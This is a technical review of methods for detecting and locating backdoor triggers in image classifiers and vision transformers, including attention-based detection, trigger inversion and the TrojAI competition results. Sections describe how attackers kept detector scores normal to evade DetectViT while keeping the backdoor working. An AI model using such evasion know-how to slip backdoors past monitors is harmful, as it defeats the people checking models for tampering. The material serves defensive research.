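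Another defence, tested alongside PatchSearch, doesn't look for the trigger. It pastes random crops from other images into the training pictures so that the network relies less on any small patch. On ViT-B at a 0.5% poison rate, this defence alone reduced attack success from 34.5% to 4.9%, PatchSearch alone reduced it to 0.8%, and the two together reduced it to 0.4%. Locating the patches was therefore worth the effort, though the simpler defence achieved most of the reduction.

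### Later work

No other group appears to have published a rerun of both methods, so the disagreement about PatchSearch is unresolved. Tejankar and colleagues say their method assumes a patch smaller than the objects of interest, but newer attacks don't have to use one. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an imperceptible trigger, partly because people can spot coloured patches.

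*DEFUSE* (2026) describes recent defences that also use clusters as substitute labels, but then apply detectors designed for labelled data. Other defences look for outliers among the representations. *DEFUSE* reconstructs backdoor representations as images, which would let a defender see what activates the backdoor without first choosing a region.

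## Do a vision transformer's own attention weights locate triggers?

PatchSearch ran Grad-CAM on a vision transformer, but a defender could also use the transformer's own attention weights as a map. This may help find a trigger in a suspicious image, but not when scanning a model with clean images, which contain no trigger to highlight.

### From tiles to a map

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) calls a vision transformer's tiles "patches", a term unrelated to patch triggers. An image of $H$ by $W$ pixels with tiles $P$ pixels wide has $N = HW/P^2$ tiles. A 224x224 image with 16-pixel tiles has 196 of them in a 14x14 grid, as coarse as Grad-CAM on VGG-16. A 30x30 trigger touches four to nine tiles, and the attention weights don't show where inside them it lies. Some models use 32-pixel tiles, which give a 7x7 grid for the same image.

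The network adds one more item to the sequence, the CLS token, which belongs to no tile and collects a summary of the image for the classifier. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) gives the example of a cat photograph, where the CLS token should draw mainly on the tiles with the head, tail and whiskers. Each layer has several heads, which compute separate sets of weights. In one head, the weight that the CLS token gives to tile $i$ is

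$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $q$ is a vector computed from the CLS token (its query), $k_i$ is a vector computed from the tile (its key), and $d$ is the length of both. The formula leaves out the weight that the CLS token gives to itself. Arranged in the tile grid, the weights form that head's map. ViT-Base has 12 layers of 12 heads, so one picture yields 144 maps. *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024) describes a common way to get a single map, which is to average over the heads of the last layer.

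These maps became popular because they can outline objects. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) showed this for transformers trained without labels in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, but the maps outline objects less well in ordinary classifiers. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) cites an overlap with the true objects (IoU) of 45.9% for the 2021 paper's training method and 27.3% for training with labels. *Teaching Matters* (2022) finds that the later layers of label-trained transformers give much worse maps, while the early and middle layers are more comparable.

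### Blocking the most highlighted square

*Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022) proposed a test of whether a vision transformer's map finds a trigger, and *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues, 2024), by the same group, extended it. The group used ImageNet and an attack whose poisoned images look like normal, correctly labelled members of the target class, so the 30x30 trigger appears in none of the training images. Each backdoor made the model misclassify triggered images of one class as another, such as mountain bikes as iPods, and the group averaged the results over ten such pairs.

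They used Grad-CAM for the convolutional networks and GradRollout for the transformers. GradRollout multiplies the attention weights by the gradient of the predicted class's score, averages over the heads and combines the layers. They chose it because attention weights alone are not specific to a class. The test therefore covers attention combined with gradients, not the raw weights.

They smoothed each map, put a black 30x30 square over the area with the highest values and classified the picture again.

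| Network | Attack success before | Attack success after | IoU of square and trigger | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 55.0% | 49.0% | 0.19 | 71.6% | 59.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 41.8% | 42.6% | 0.07 | 66.7% | 55.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.8% | 37.2% | 0.04 | 73.9% | 63.5% |
| ViT-Base | 61.4% | 16.4% | 0.47 | 79.0% | 76.9% |
| PatchConv | 38.4% | 14.4% | 0.27 | 80.3% | 76.0% |
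| CaiT | 81.6% | 31.0% | 0.66 | 81.7% | 74.2% |

Blocking removed about three quarters of the successful attacks on ViT-Base and none on the ResNets. It also raised the share of trigger-carrying images that ViT-Base classified correctly from 21.4% to 66.0%.

The squares still missed a good part of the trigger. The square and the trigger are the same size, so an average IoU of 0.47 means that the squares covered at most 64% of the trigger on average. Blocking also worked better for some class pairs than for others. On ViT-Base, it cut the attack's success rate from 84% to 6% when the attack turned locomotives into tiger beetles, but only from 68% to 30% when the attack turned mountain bikes into iPods.

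Subramanya and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks fail because of their architecture, not the type of map. They also tried Score-CAM and FullGrad on ResNet-18, and neither reduced the attack's success. But they did not try LIME, occlusion or the plain input gradient, which often located triggers in convolutional networks better than Grad-CAM in the earlier coverage tests. Those tests used visible triggers that were present in the training data, and such triggers may be easier to locate than one the network has never seen.

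The attack succeeded about equally often on PatchConv and ResNet-18, but PatchConv's IoU was almost four times as high, so a weaker attack doesn't explain the difference. Failed attacks could lower the average IoU, because the map then explains the true class and there is little reason for it to highlight the trigger. PatchConv is a convolutional network with an attention layer at the end in place of average pooling. An attention layer that collects information for the classifier may therefore be enough to produce a useful map, without a full transformer.

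Subramanya and colleagues varied the black square from 10x10 to 70x70 pixels. The attack succeeded least often when the square matched the trigger's size, but every size made it succeed less often than no blocking did.

Blocking the highlighted square helped less against triggers without a location. With WaNet's warp on ViT-Base, it reduced attack success from 41.8% to 36.0%, while blocking a random square reduced it to 39.6%. The supplement to *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports a drop from 86% to 65.2% with a blended Hello Kitty pattern, but gives no random-square result for that pattern.

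### How triggers change the heads

*DetectViT* compares the raw attention weights of different heads. On a clean image, the heads should favour different regions but concentrate their weight to a similar degree. A conspicuous patch trigger draws nearly all the heads to the same place. A blended trigger adds a little of the pattern to every tile and affects the heads unevenly, so some spread their weight over most of the image while others concentrate on the few tiles where the pattern is clearest.

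The method computes one score for each effect. Let $a^{(\ell,h)}$ be the weights of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ over all the tiles. The consistency score averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of heads in a layer and takes the highest layer:

$$S_{\text{cons}} = \max_{\ell}\; \underset{h<h'}{\text{mean}}\; \frac{a^{(\ell,h)} \cdot a^{(\ell,h')}}{\lVert a^{(\ell,h)}\rVert\, \lVert a^{(\ell,h')}\rVert}$$

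The other score uses entropy, which is low when a head concentrates on a few tiles and high when it spreads its weight evenly. It is the variance of the entropy across the heads, again in the highest layer:

$$S_{\text{var}} = \max_{\ell}\; \text{Var}_h\Big(-\sum_{i} a_i^{(\ell,h)} \log a_i^{(\ell,h)}\Big)$$

If two heads assign four tiles the weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1), the products of matching weights sum to 0.07 + 0.07 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.16. The squared length of each list is 0.52, so the cosine similarity is 0.16 / 0.52 = 0.31. The table shows three other pairs.

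| First head | Second head | Cosine similarity | Entropies | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.94 and 0.94 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 0.94 and 0.94 | 0 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.52 | 1.39 and 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 1.39 and 1.39 | 0 |

The last pair shows a weakness of the consistency score. Two heads that spread their weight evenly get the same score as two heads that agree on a single tile. This may be why even clean images score high. In the most consistent layer of the three models attacked with patches, clean images averaged between 0.84 and 0.93, and images with triggers averaged 0.98 to 1.00.

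To set the thresholds, the defender computes both scores for a set of clean images, 128 by default, which can come from an unrelated dataset. Each threshold is that score's mean plus three standard deviations, and an image counts as suspicious if either of its scores exceeds the threshold. For example, if clean scores have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.04, the threshold is 0.92.

### Results on four attacks

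The researchers tested DetectViT on two image classifiers, the image-text model CLIP, and the vision encoder of LLaVA, a model that describes images in words. Each cell gives the share of images with triggers that were detected, then the share of clean images wrongly flagged.

| Attack | Trigger | Both scores | Consistency only | Entropy variance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | One patch in the corner | 100% / 1.58% | 100% / 0.54% | 80.4% / 1.06% |
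| TrojViT | Several patches, placed differently in each image | 90.8% / 5.94% | 90.4% / 4.22% | 44.2% / 1.76% |
| BadCLIP | One patch in the centre | 100% / 0.17% | 100% / 0.02% | 89.5% / 0.16% |
| BadVision | Blended over the whole image | 96.0% / 3.00% | 0% / 0% | 96.0% / 3.00% |

The consistency score alone was enough to detect the three patch attacks, but it missed every blended trigger. The entropy variance also detected most of the BadViT and BadCLIP images, which is surprising if all the heads concentrate on one tile. However, each score is taken from the layer where it is highest, so the heads may agree in one layer and differ in another. The form of the trigger doesn't always determine which score rises. DRUPE also uses a patch trigger, but it raised the entropy variance instead of the consistency, and DetectViT still found 95.6% of its images.

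These four triggers suit the method in two ways. The attackers optimised all of them, and designed BadViT's specifically to attract attention. BadViT's trigger also fills exactly one tile, and BadCLIP's 32x32 trigger does too if it is exactly centred, because it then covers the middle tile of the 7x7 grid. A trigger that straddles several tiles might affect the heads less. On five further attacks, including one that hides its trigger in low image frequencies, DetectViT detected 93.4% to 99.4% of the triggered images and flagged 0.6% to 7.1% of the clean ones.

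In theory, a threshold at three standard deviations should flag fewer than 0.15% of clean images per score, but three of the four rates above are at least ten times as high. The scores of the clean test images were close to a normal distribution around their own mean, so the excess probably arises because the calibration images differ from the pictures the model receives. The 0.17% for BadCLIP comes from calibrating with iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs. With the six other datasets tested, the rate was between 2.65% and 8.52%, and the median over all seven was 6.34%. On the 47,500 clean images in that test, a rate of 0.17% means about 80 false alarms, and the median rate means about 3,000. Calibrating on trusted pictures from the system's own camera or website would probably help.

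### Attackers who avoid the scores

The DetectViT paper also tests attackers who try to keep the scores normal. When they kept only the consistency score normal for BadViT and BadCLIP, the entropy variance rose and DetectViT still caught every image. When they tried to keep both scores normal, DetectViT still caught every BadViT image, and the model's clean accuracy fell from 83% to 41%. DetectViT caught only 0.3% of BadCLIP images, but the attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 15%. The results for TrojViT did not change because it does not modify the encoder that computes the attention weights.

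The results for BadVision don't support *DetectViT*'s conclusion that its signals are unavoidable fingerprints of backdoors in vision transformers. An attacker who avoided only the entropy variance signal escaped detection entirely and still succeeded 35% of the time, and the model captioned clean images about as well as before. An attacker with many attempts might accept that rate. Karayalçin and colleagues also cite two published attacks that aim to evade attention-based detection, but *DetectViT*'s experiments include neither.

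### From a flagged image to a region

DetectViT flags images but does not search for regions. Both of its scores summarise the weights over all tiles and discard their positions. A defender could take the layer with the highest consistency, average the weights across its heads and use the tiles with the highest averages as a candidate region for the paste test. The paper doesn't measure how often those tiles would contain the trigger. If the entropy variance caused the flag, there might be no single region to find, as with BadVision's blended pattern. Models without a CLS token would need a different map.

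DetectViT took between 0.012 and 0.023 seconds to score each image, and most of that was the forward pass that the model needs anyway. BackdoorIDS took between 0.17 and 3.3 seconds on the same models. A defender could therefore run DetectViT on every incoming image and use slower searches only on the ones it flags.

### Does attention cause the backdoor's effect?

In a standard vision transformer, tiles exchange information only through attention, so a trigger in the corner has to reach the CLS token that way. It doesn't need an unusually large attention weight to do so, because a tile's contribution is its weight multiplied by the content it passes on. For example, a tile with a weight of 0.05 and a content value of 20 contributes 1, while a tile with a weight of 0.5 and a value of 0.1 contributes only 0.05, even though the second tile stands out more on the attention map.

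A large attention weight on the trigger doesn't have to come from the backdoor either. In their main experiments, Subramanya and colleagues trained only the last layer, so the raw attention weights were the same with and without the backdoor. Only the gradients in GradRollout could reflect it. TrojViT also leaves the encoder unchanged, but its triggers disturb the attention heads enough for DetectViT to catch 90.8% of the triggers. The researchers note that DetectViT's scores respond to any trigger that influences attention, including adversarial examples. An alarm is therefore evidence that the image is unusual, but it doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor.

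Karayalçin and colleagues tested causation more directly, using the backdoor directions mentioned earlier. In 33 transformers whose backdoors worked at least 90% of the time, they added the direction to the activations of clean images, which contained no trigger for the heads to converge on. Adding it to all the tokens moved 93.7% of the images to the target class, and adding it to the CLS token alone moved 67.6%. The backdoor can therefore work without any attention to a trigger's location once the information has reached the CLS token.

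They then removed the direction from the network's weights. If $\hat{r}$ is the direction scaled to length 1 and $W$ is a matrix that writes into the activations, the new matrix is

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{T} W$$

and its output no longer has a component along $\hat{r}$. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The exception was a blended backdoor on CIFAR-100, which still worked more than half of the time in one network. This is strong evidence that the direction causes the backdoor's effect, but finding it requires the trigger, so a defender can't use the procedure to search for one.

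The experiments also show at which layers the trigger's information reaches the CLS token. Adding the direction to that token had little effect in the early layers, then started to work within two or three layers. The change came earlier for faint triggers such as WaNet than for fixed patches. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that single tiles are enough to detect a faint change, whereas detecting a patch depends on its position. In a smaller transformer with a patch trigger, adding the direction worked only in the last few layers. DetectViT's scores also tend to peak in the deeper layers. That would fit with the heads carrying the patch's information to the CLS token there, but neither study measured both effects in the same network.

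Subramanya and colleagues came closest to testing the role of attention in backdoors. They replaced the self-attention in a small transformer with layers that mix the tiles in fixed proportions, whatever the image contains. A backdoor with a visible patch still worked 54.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% in the original, and clean accuracy fell from 78.2% to 72.7%. Attention that adapts to the image therefore seems to help the backdoor, but the backdoor can work without it.

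A more decisive experiment would run the model on an image with the trigger while forcing its heads to use the attention weights from the clean version of the same image. If the backdoor stopped working, that would show that the trigger works partly by changing attention. None of these studies reports such a test.

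## What else narrows the search, and does it do better?

A defender with only the model and some clean images can also narrow the search without an attention map, by assuming something about the trigger's shape or by searching the network's internal features instead of the pixels.

### TABOR: penalties for implausible triggers

Before designing TABOR, Guo and colleagues ran plain trigger inversion on a clean and a backdoored traffic-sign classifier. The false triggers were very large, scattered over the image, or placed on top of the sign. The correct one covered the real trigger but also included extra pixels around it. TABOR keeps the Neural Cleanse loss and adds a penalty for each of these faults.

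| Penalty | What it measures | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|
| Size | L1 and L2 norms of the mask, and of the pattern outside it | Shrinks the trigger |
| Scatter | Squared differences between neighbouring mask values | Favours compact shapes |
| Blocking | Loss for the true class after blacking out the masked area | Moves the trigger off the main object |
| Explanation | Loss for the target class when the network sees only the trigger | Requires the trigger to work on its own |

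The last penalty comes from explanation methods that look for the smallest set of pixels that preserves a prediction. In a stamped image, that set should be the trigger itself. If the mask $m$ contains only zeros and ones, keeping just the masked pixels of the stamped image removes the original picture:

$$\big((1-m)\,x + m\,p\big)\,m = m\,p$$

TABOR uses the idea behind attention maps to check a trigger it has already proposed, so it doesn't need an attention map of a clean image. A trigger with harmless extra pixels may still work on its own and pass this check, so the size penalty has to remove those pixels.

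Guo and colleagues also replace mask size as the measure of suspicion. Their score for each class is

$$A = \log(\text{size}) + \log(\text{scatter}) - \log(a_{\text{attack}}) - \log(a_{\text{crop}}) - \log(a_{\text{alone}})$$

with size and scatter expressed as fractions of their maximum. The three $a$ terms are the share of stamped images that reach the target class, the accuracy after removing the trigger, and the accuracy with which the network assigns the trigger alone to the target class. Take a 4x4 square in the corner of a 32x32 image, with rates of 1, 0.95 and 1. Its score is −8.9. Sixty scattered pixels with rates of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.6 score −3.6. TABOR then looks for unusually low scores with the same median-based test as Neural Cleanse.

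In their main tests, Guo and colleagues ran TABOR on 20 backdoored networks for GTSRB and 20 for a 50-class subset of ImageNet. The triggers were squares and Firefox logos of various sizes, all in the corners of images. They report that TABOR correctly distinguished backdoored from clean networks in every setting, although it typically also flagged classes that the backdoor didn't target. The next table averages their figures for how well the reconstructed triggers matched the real ones, using coverage and tightness as defined earlier.

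| Dataset | Neural Cleanse: coverage | Neural Cleanse: tightness | TABOR: coverage | TABOR: tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.82 |

TABOR usually reconstructed only part of the trigger, but most of what it reconstructed was in the right place, so a defender could search the area around it. TABOR was less reliable with the logos on ImageNet, where coverage was below 0.3 in all ten cases.

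Guo and colleagues assume that triggers sit in corners. This is a serious restriction, because the blocking penalty would push the search away from a sticker in the middle of a stop sign. They also assume that the defender sees only the model's outputs, but they optimise by gradient descent, which normally requires the weights.

### TopoTrigger: few connected pieces, several candidates

*Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) makes a weaker assumption about shape. Its method, TopoTrigger, favours a mask with few separate pieces, regardless of location, and penalises the mask's size and spread.

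To count the pieces in a mask with values between 0 and 1, TopoTrigger treats the mask as a landscape that emerges as the water level falls. Each peak appears as an island at its own height (its birth) and later joins a higher island at the saddle between them (its death). The penalty is

$$L_{\text{topo}} = \sum_{\text{all peaks but the most prominent}} (\text{birth} - \text{death})^2$$

Suppose the peaks have heights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. The second joins the first at 0.1, and the third joins the second at 0.4. The penalty is (0.6 − 0.1)² + (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.26. Gradient descent lowers the smaller peaks and raises the saddles, so small pieces either vanish or merge with the main one.

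Unlike the topological penalty, TABOR's scatter penalty also depends on the trigger's outline. Away from the image's edge, a 4x4 square has a scatter of 16, a line of 16 pixels has 34, and 16 isolated pixels have 64. The topological penalty is 0 for both the square and the line, and 15 for the isolated pixels.

The search pushes images out of their true class without specifying a new one, so they may end up in a class the attacker didn't choose. To reduce this risk, TopoTrigger runs the search three times and rewards each new trigger for differing from the earlier ones. It then describes all the candidates by features such as size, position and number of pieces. A small network, trained on other models labelled as clean or backdoored, uses these features to classify the model.

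Hu and colleagues tested it on data from TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA. The first four rounds each have at least 1,000 networks that classify synthetic traffic signs. Round 1 uses polygons of varying shape, size and colour as triggers. Later rounds add photo filters and more architectures, and round 4 has triggers that work only under certain conditions. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

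| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| TABOR | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| TopoTrigger with labelled networks | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| TopoTrigger without labelled networks | – | – | – | 0.63 |

The last row is the fair comparison for a defender who has only one model, and the lead there is almost gone. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the labelled networks account for part of the improvement. On round 4, removing the topological penalty lowered the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.89, and using one candidate instead of three lowered it to 0.85. With only 25 labelled networks for training, the AUROC was 0.77 for the full method, 0.73 without the penalty and 0.68 with one candidate. Trying several different candidates therefore seems to have helped more than favouring connected ones, though the results varied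 by up to 0.06 between test splits.

### One search for all classes

Neural Cleanse and TABOR repeat the search for every possible target class. Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, avoid this with a method called STS. A working trigger sends every image to the same class, so the network's outputs for different images become almost identical. STS looks for the pattern that has this effect, whatever the class:

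$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \sum_{j \neq k} \lVert f(x'_j) - f(x'_k) \rVert_2 + \lambda\,|m|$$

It then stamps the pattern on clean images, records the share $p_i$ of images that the network assigns to each class, and computes the entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. The entropy is zero if all the images are assigned to one class. If 99% are assigned to one of 43 classes and the rest are spread evenly over the others, it is 0.135. Harikumar and colleagues use this value as the threshold for GTSRB, and 0.113 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Unlike A2P's thresholds, these follow from the number of classes and an assumed attack success rate, so the defender doesn't need to tune them on other models.

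The tests used 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks per dataset, with square patches from 2x2 to 8x8 pixels. STS separated the two groups perfectly. The highest entropy among the backdoored networks was 0.011, and the lowest among the clean ones was 2.55. Neural Cleanse had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.68 on GTSRB and 0.96 on CIFAR-10. Its anomaly index was above the cut-off of 2 for every backdoored network, so the score of 0.68 implies that it wrongly flagged about 47 of the 50 clean GTSRB networks. On CIFAR-10, a cut-off of 10 would have separated the two groups perfectly, so Neural Cleanse did worse than STS there only because of its threshold.

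Scanning ten GTSRB networks took about two hours with STS and more than nine with Neural Cleanse. The speedup is much less than 43-fold, so a single STS search must take longer than a Neural Cleanse search for one class.

Harikumar and colleagues trained these small networks, which had two convolutional layers, so that the triggers worked anywhere in the image, leaving no single location to find. The search also didn't reliably recover the trigger's appearance. When they repeated it from 50 starting points on each of ten networks, they usually got four to six groups of patches per network. All the patches worked, but only some resembled the original trigger. STS could also fail if a backdoor sends different images to different classes, because the outputs would no longer be alike.

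### Searching the network's features

A trigger such as a warp or a photo filter has no compact mask in the image, but it may still produce a consistent change inside the network. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang and colleagues propose FeatureRE, a method based on this idea. In the backdoored networks they examined, images with the trigger produced similar values in a small group of neurons, regardless of what else was in the image.

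FeatureRE splits the network after its last convolutional layer. It searches for a mask and a pattern over that layer's activations while training a second network to alter clean images so that they produce the same pattern. To keep the result plausible, the altered images must stay close to the originals, their masked activations must vary little, and the mask may cover only about 5% of the features. FeatureRE reports a backdoor if inserting the pattern makes the network assign more than 80% of the images to one class.

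In the researchers' own tests on CIFAR-10, with ten clean images per class, FeatureRE correctly classified 98% of networks for patch triggers, 93% for photo filters and WaNet, and 95% for Input-Aware. TABOR reached 93% for patches but only 50% to 55% for the other three, where guessing would give 50%. FeatureRE's accuracy dropped to 65% against an attacker who trained the network to mix the trigger's features with ordinary ones, although this reduced the network's accuracy on clean images from 94% to 87%.

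*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each neuron's weights and bias by factors close to 1, chosen to raise the loss on clean images. Like A2P, it relies on the premise that a backdoored network's errors favour the target class, but it perturbs weights rather than pixels, so a fixed pixel budget can't make the perturbation too weak to imitate a patch. BAN then learns which features the network needs for correct predictions, suppresses them, and checks whether the remaining features lead the network to put the images in one class.

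Xu and colleagues ran several scanners on the same CIFAR-10 networks. Each row below covers 60 networks, 20 from each of three architectures, and each cell gives the number flagged as backdoored.

| Networks | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | FeatureRE | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Patch | 56 | 56 | 46 | 59 |
| Blended | 59 | 59 | 48 | 55 |
| WaNet | 34 | 27 | 47 | 59 |
| Input-Aware | 0 | 0 | 37 | 59 |
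| BPP | 9 | 11 | 33 | 58 |

The pixel-based methods worked well on patches and blended patterns but missed every Input-Aware backdoor. FeatureRE covered more types of trigger but missed more patches. Xu and colleagues suggest that a simple patch leaves a weaker mark on the features than a warp does, and that methods tuned to strong marks miss it. FeatureRE did much worse in this comparison than in its own paper, so BAN's lead also needs confirmation from a group that didn't design it.

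BAN doesn't loop over the classes. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it took 56 seconds, while FeatureRE took 298. On the deeper DenseNet-121, BAN took 134 seconds and FeatureRE took 6,054.

Neither BAN nor FeatureRE proposes a region of the image. BAN produces weight changes and a mask over features. FeatureRE produces altered images, and a defender could subtract the originals to see where they differ, but the search doesn't constrain those differences to be compact or to cover the trigger.

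### Generating triggers without data

*DISTIL* (2025) needs no training data. It creates possible triggers by guided diffusion: a generative network turns random noise into an image in many small steps, and an extra signal steers each step. The search is limited to patterns the generator can produce, so the method relies less on rules about size or shape. But as with targeted perturbations, a successful pattern may work through the class's normal features rather than a backdoor, and a pattern made without a photograph may not show where the attacker placed the trigger.

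### What worked in the TrojAI programme

TrojAI is a broader test than any single paper because many teams submitted detectors. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) explains that most rounds supplied labelled networks for building a detector, which the organisers evaluated on separate test and holdout networks.

The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), identifies two main detection strategies. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model on any input. It was fast and worked best on smaller models when reference models were available for comparison, but it became much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion took more computation but was "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as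 models grew. That judgement covers language models and other systems as well as image classifiers, and the report warns that techniques that work in one domain often fail in another.

Reese and colleagues classify SRI International's work on anomalies in attention and attribution patterns as trigger inversion. Their executive summary gives a favourable rating to trigger inversion as a whole, which isn't evidence that these patterns improved detection. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020) also applied attributions to TrojAI's first three rounds, training its detector on 80% of the networks. This way of recognising a backdoored model doesn't require attributions to locate the trigger, and it needs labelled networks that someone scanning a single downloaded model may not have.

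The programme also found "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit some of them like planted triggers. Finding one reveals a real weakness but doesn't prove tampering, whether the scanner uses attention maps or another method to narrow the search.

### Compared with map-guided search

The methods differ in what they need and in what they return.

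| Method | Material besides the model | Separate searches by class? | Triggers it suits | Location in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2P | Clean images (5 to 40 per class in tests) | No | Patches, blended patterns, warps | Scattered pixels, different for each image |
| TABOR | Clean images | Yes | Compact patches in corners | A mask, often incomplete |
| TopoTrigger | A few clean images; labelled networks for good results | Yes, for each starting class | Connected patches; filters through a separate search | A mask for patches |
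| STS | Clean images, labels not needed | No | Small patches that work anywhere | None |
| FeatureRE | About 10 clean images per class | Yes | Patches, filters, warps, sample-specific triggers | None |
| BAN | Clean images equal to 1% of the training set | No | Patches, blended patterns, warps, sample-specific triggers | None |

None of the comparisons described here includes A2P, so they don't show whether its gradient guidance beats these alternatives. Most of the studies include Neural Cleanse, but its results vary too much between them for it to serve as a common baseline. It wrongly flagged none of the 60 clean networks in the BAN tests but about 47 of 50 in the STS tests on GTSRB, and it did no better than chance on TrojAI's first round. Differences that large between test set-ups could easily hide A2P's average lead of 13 points over Neural Cleanse.
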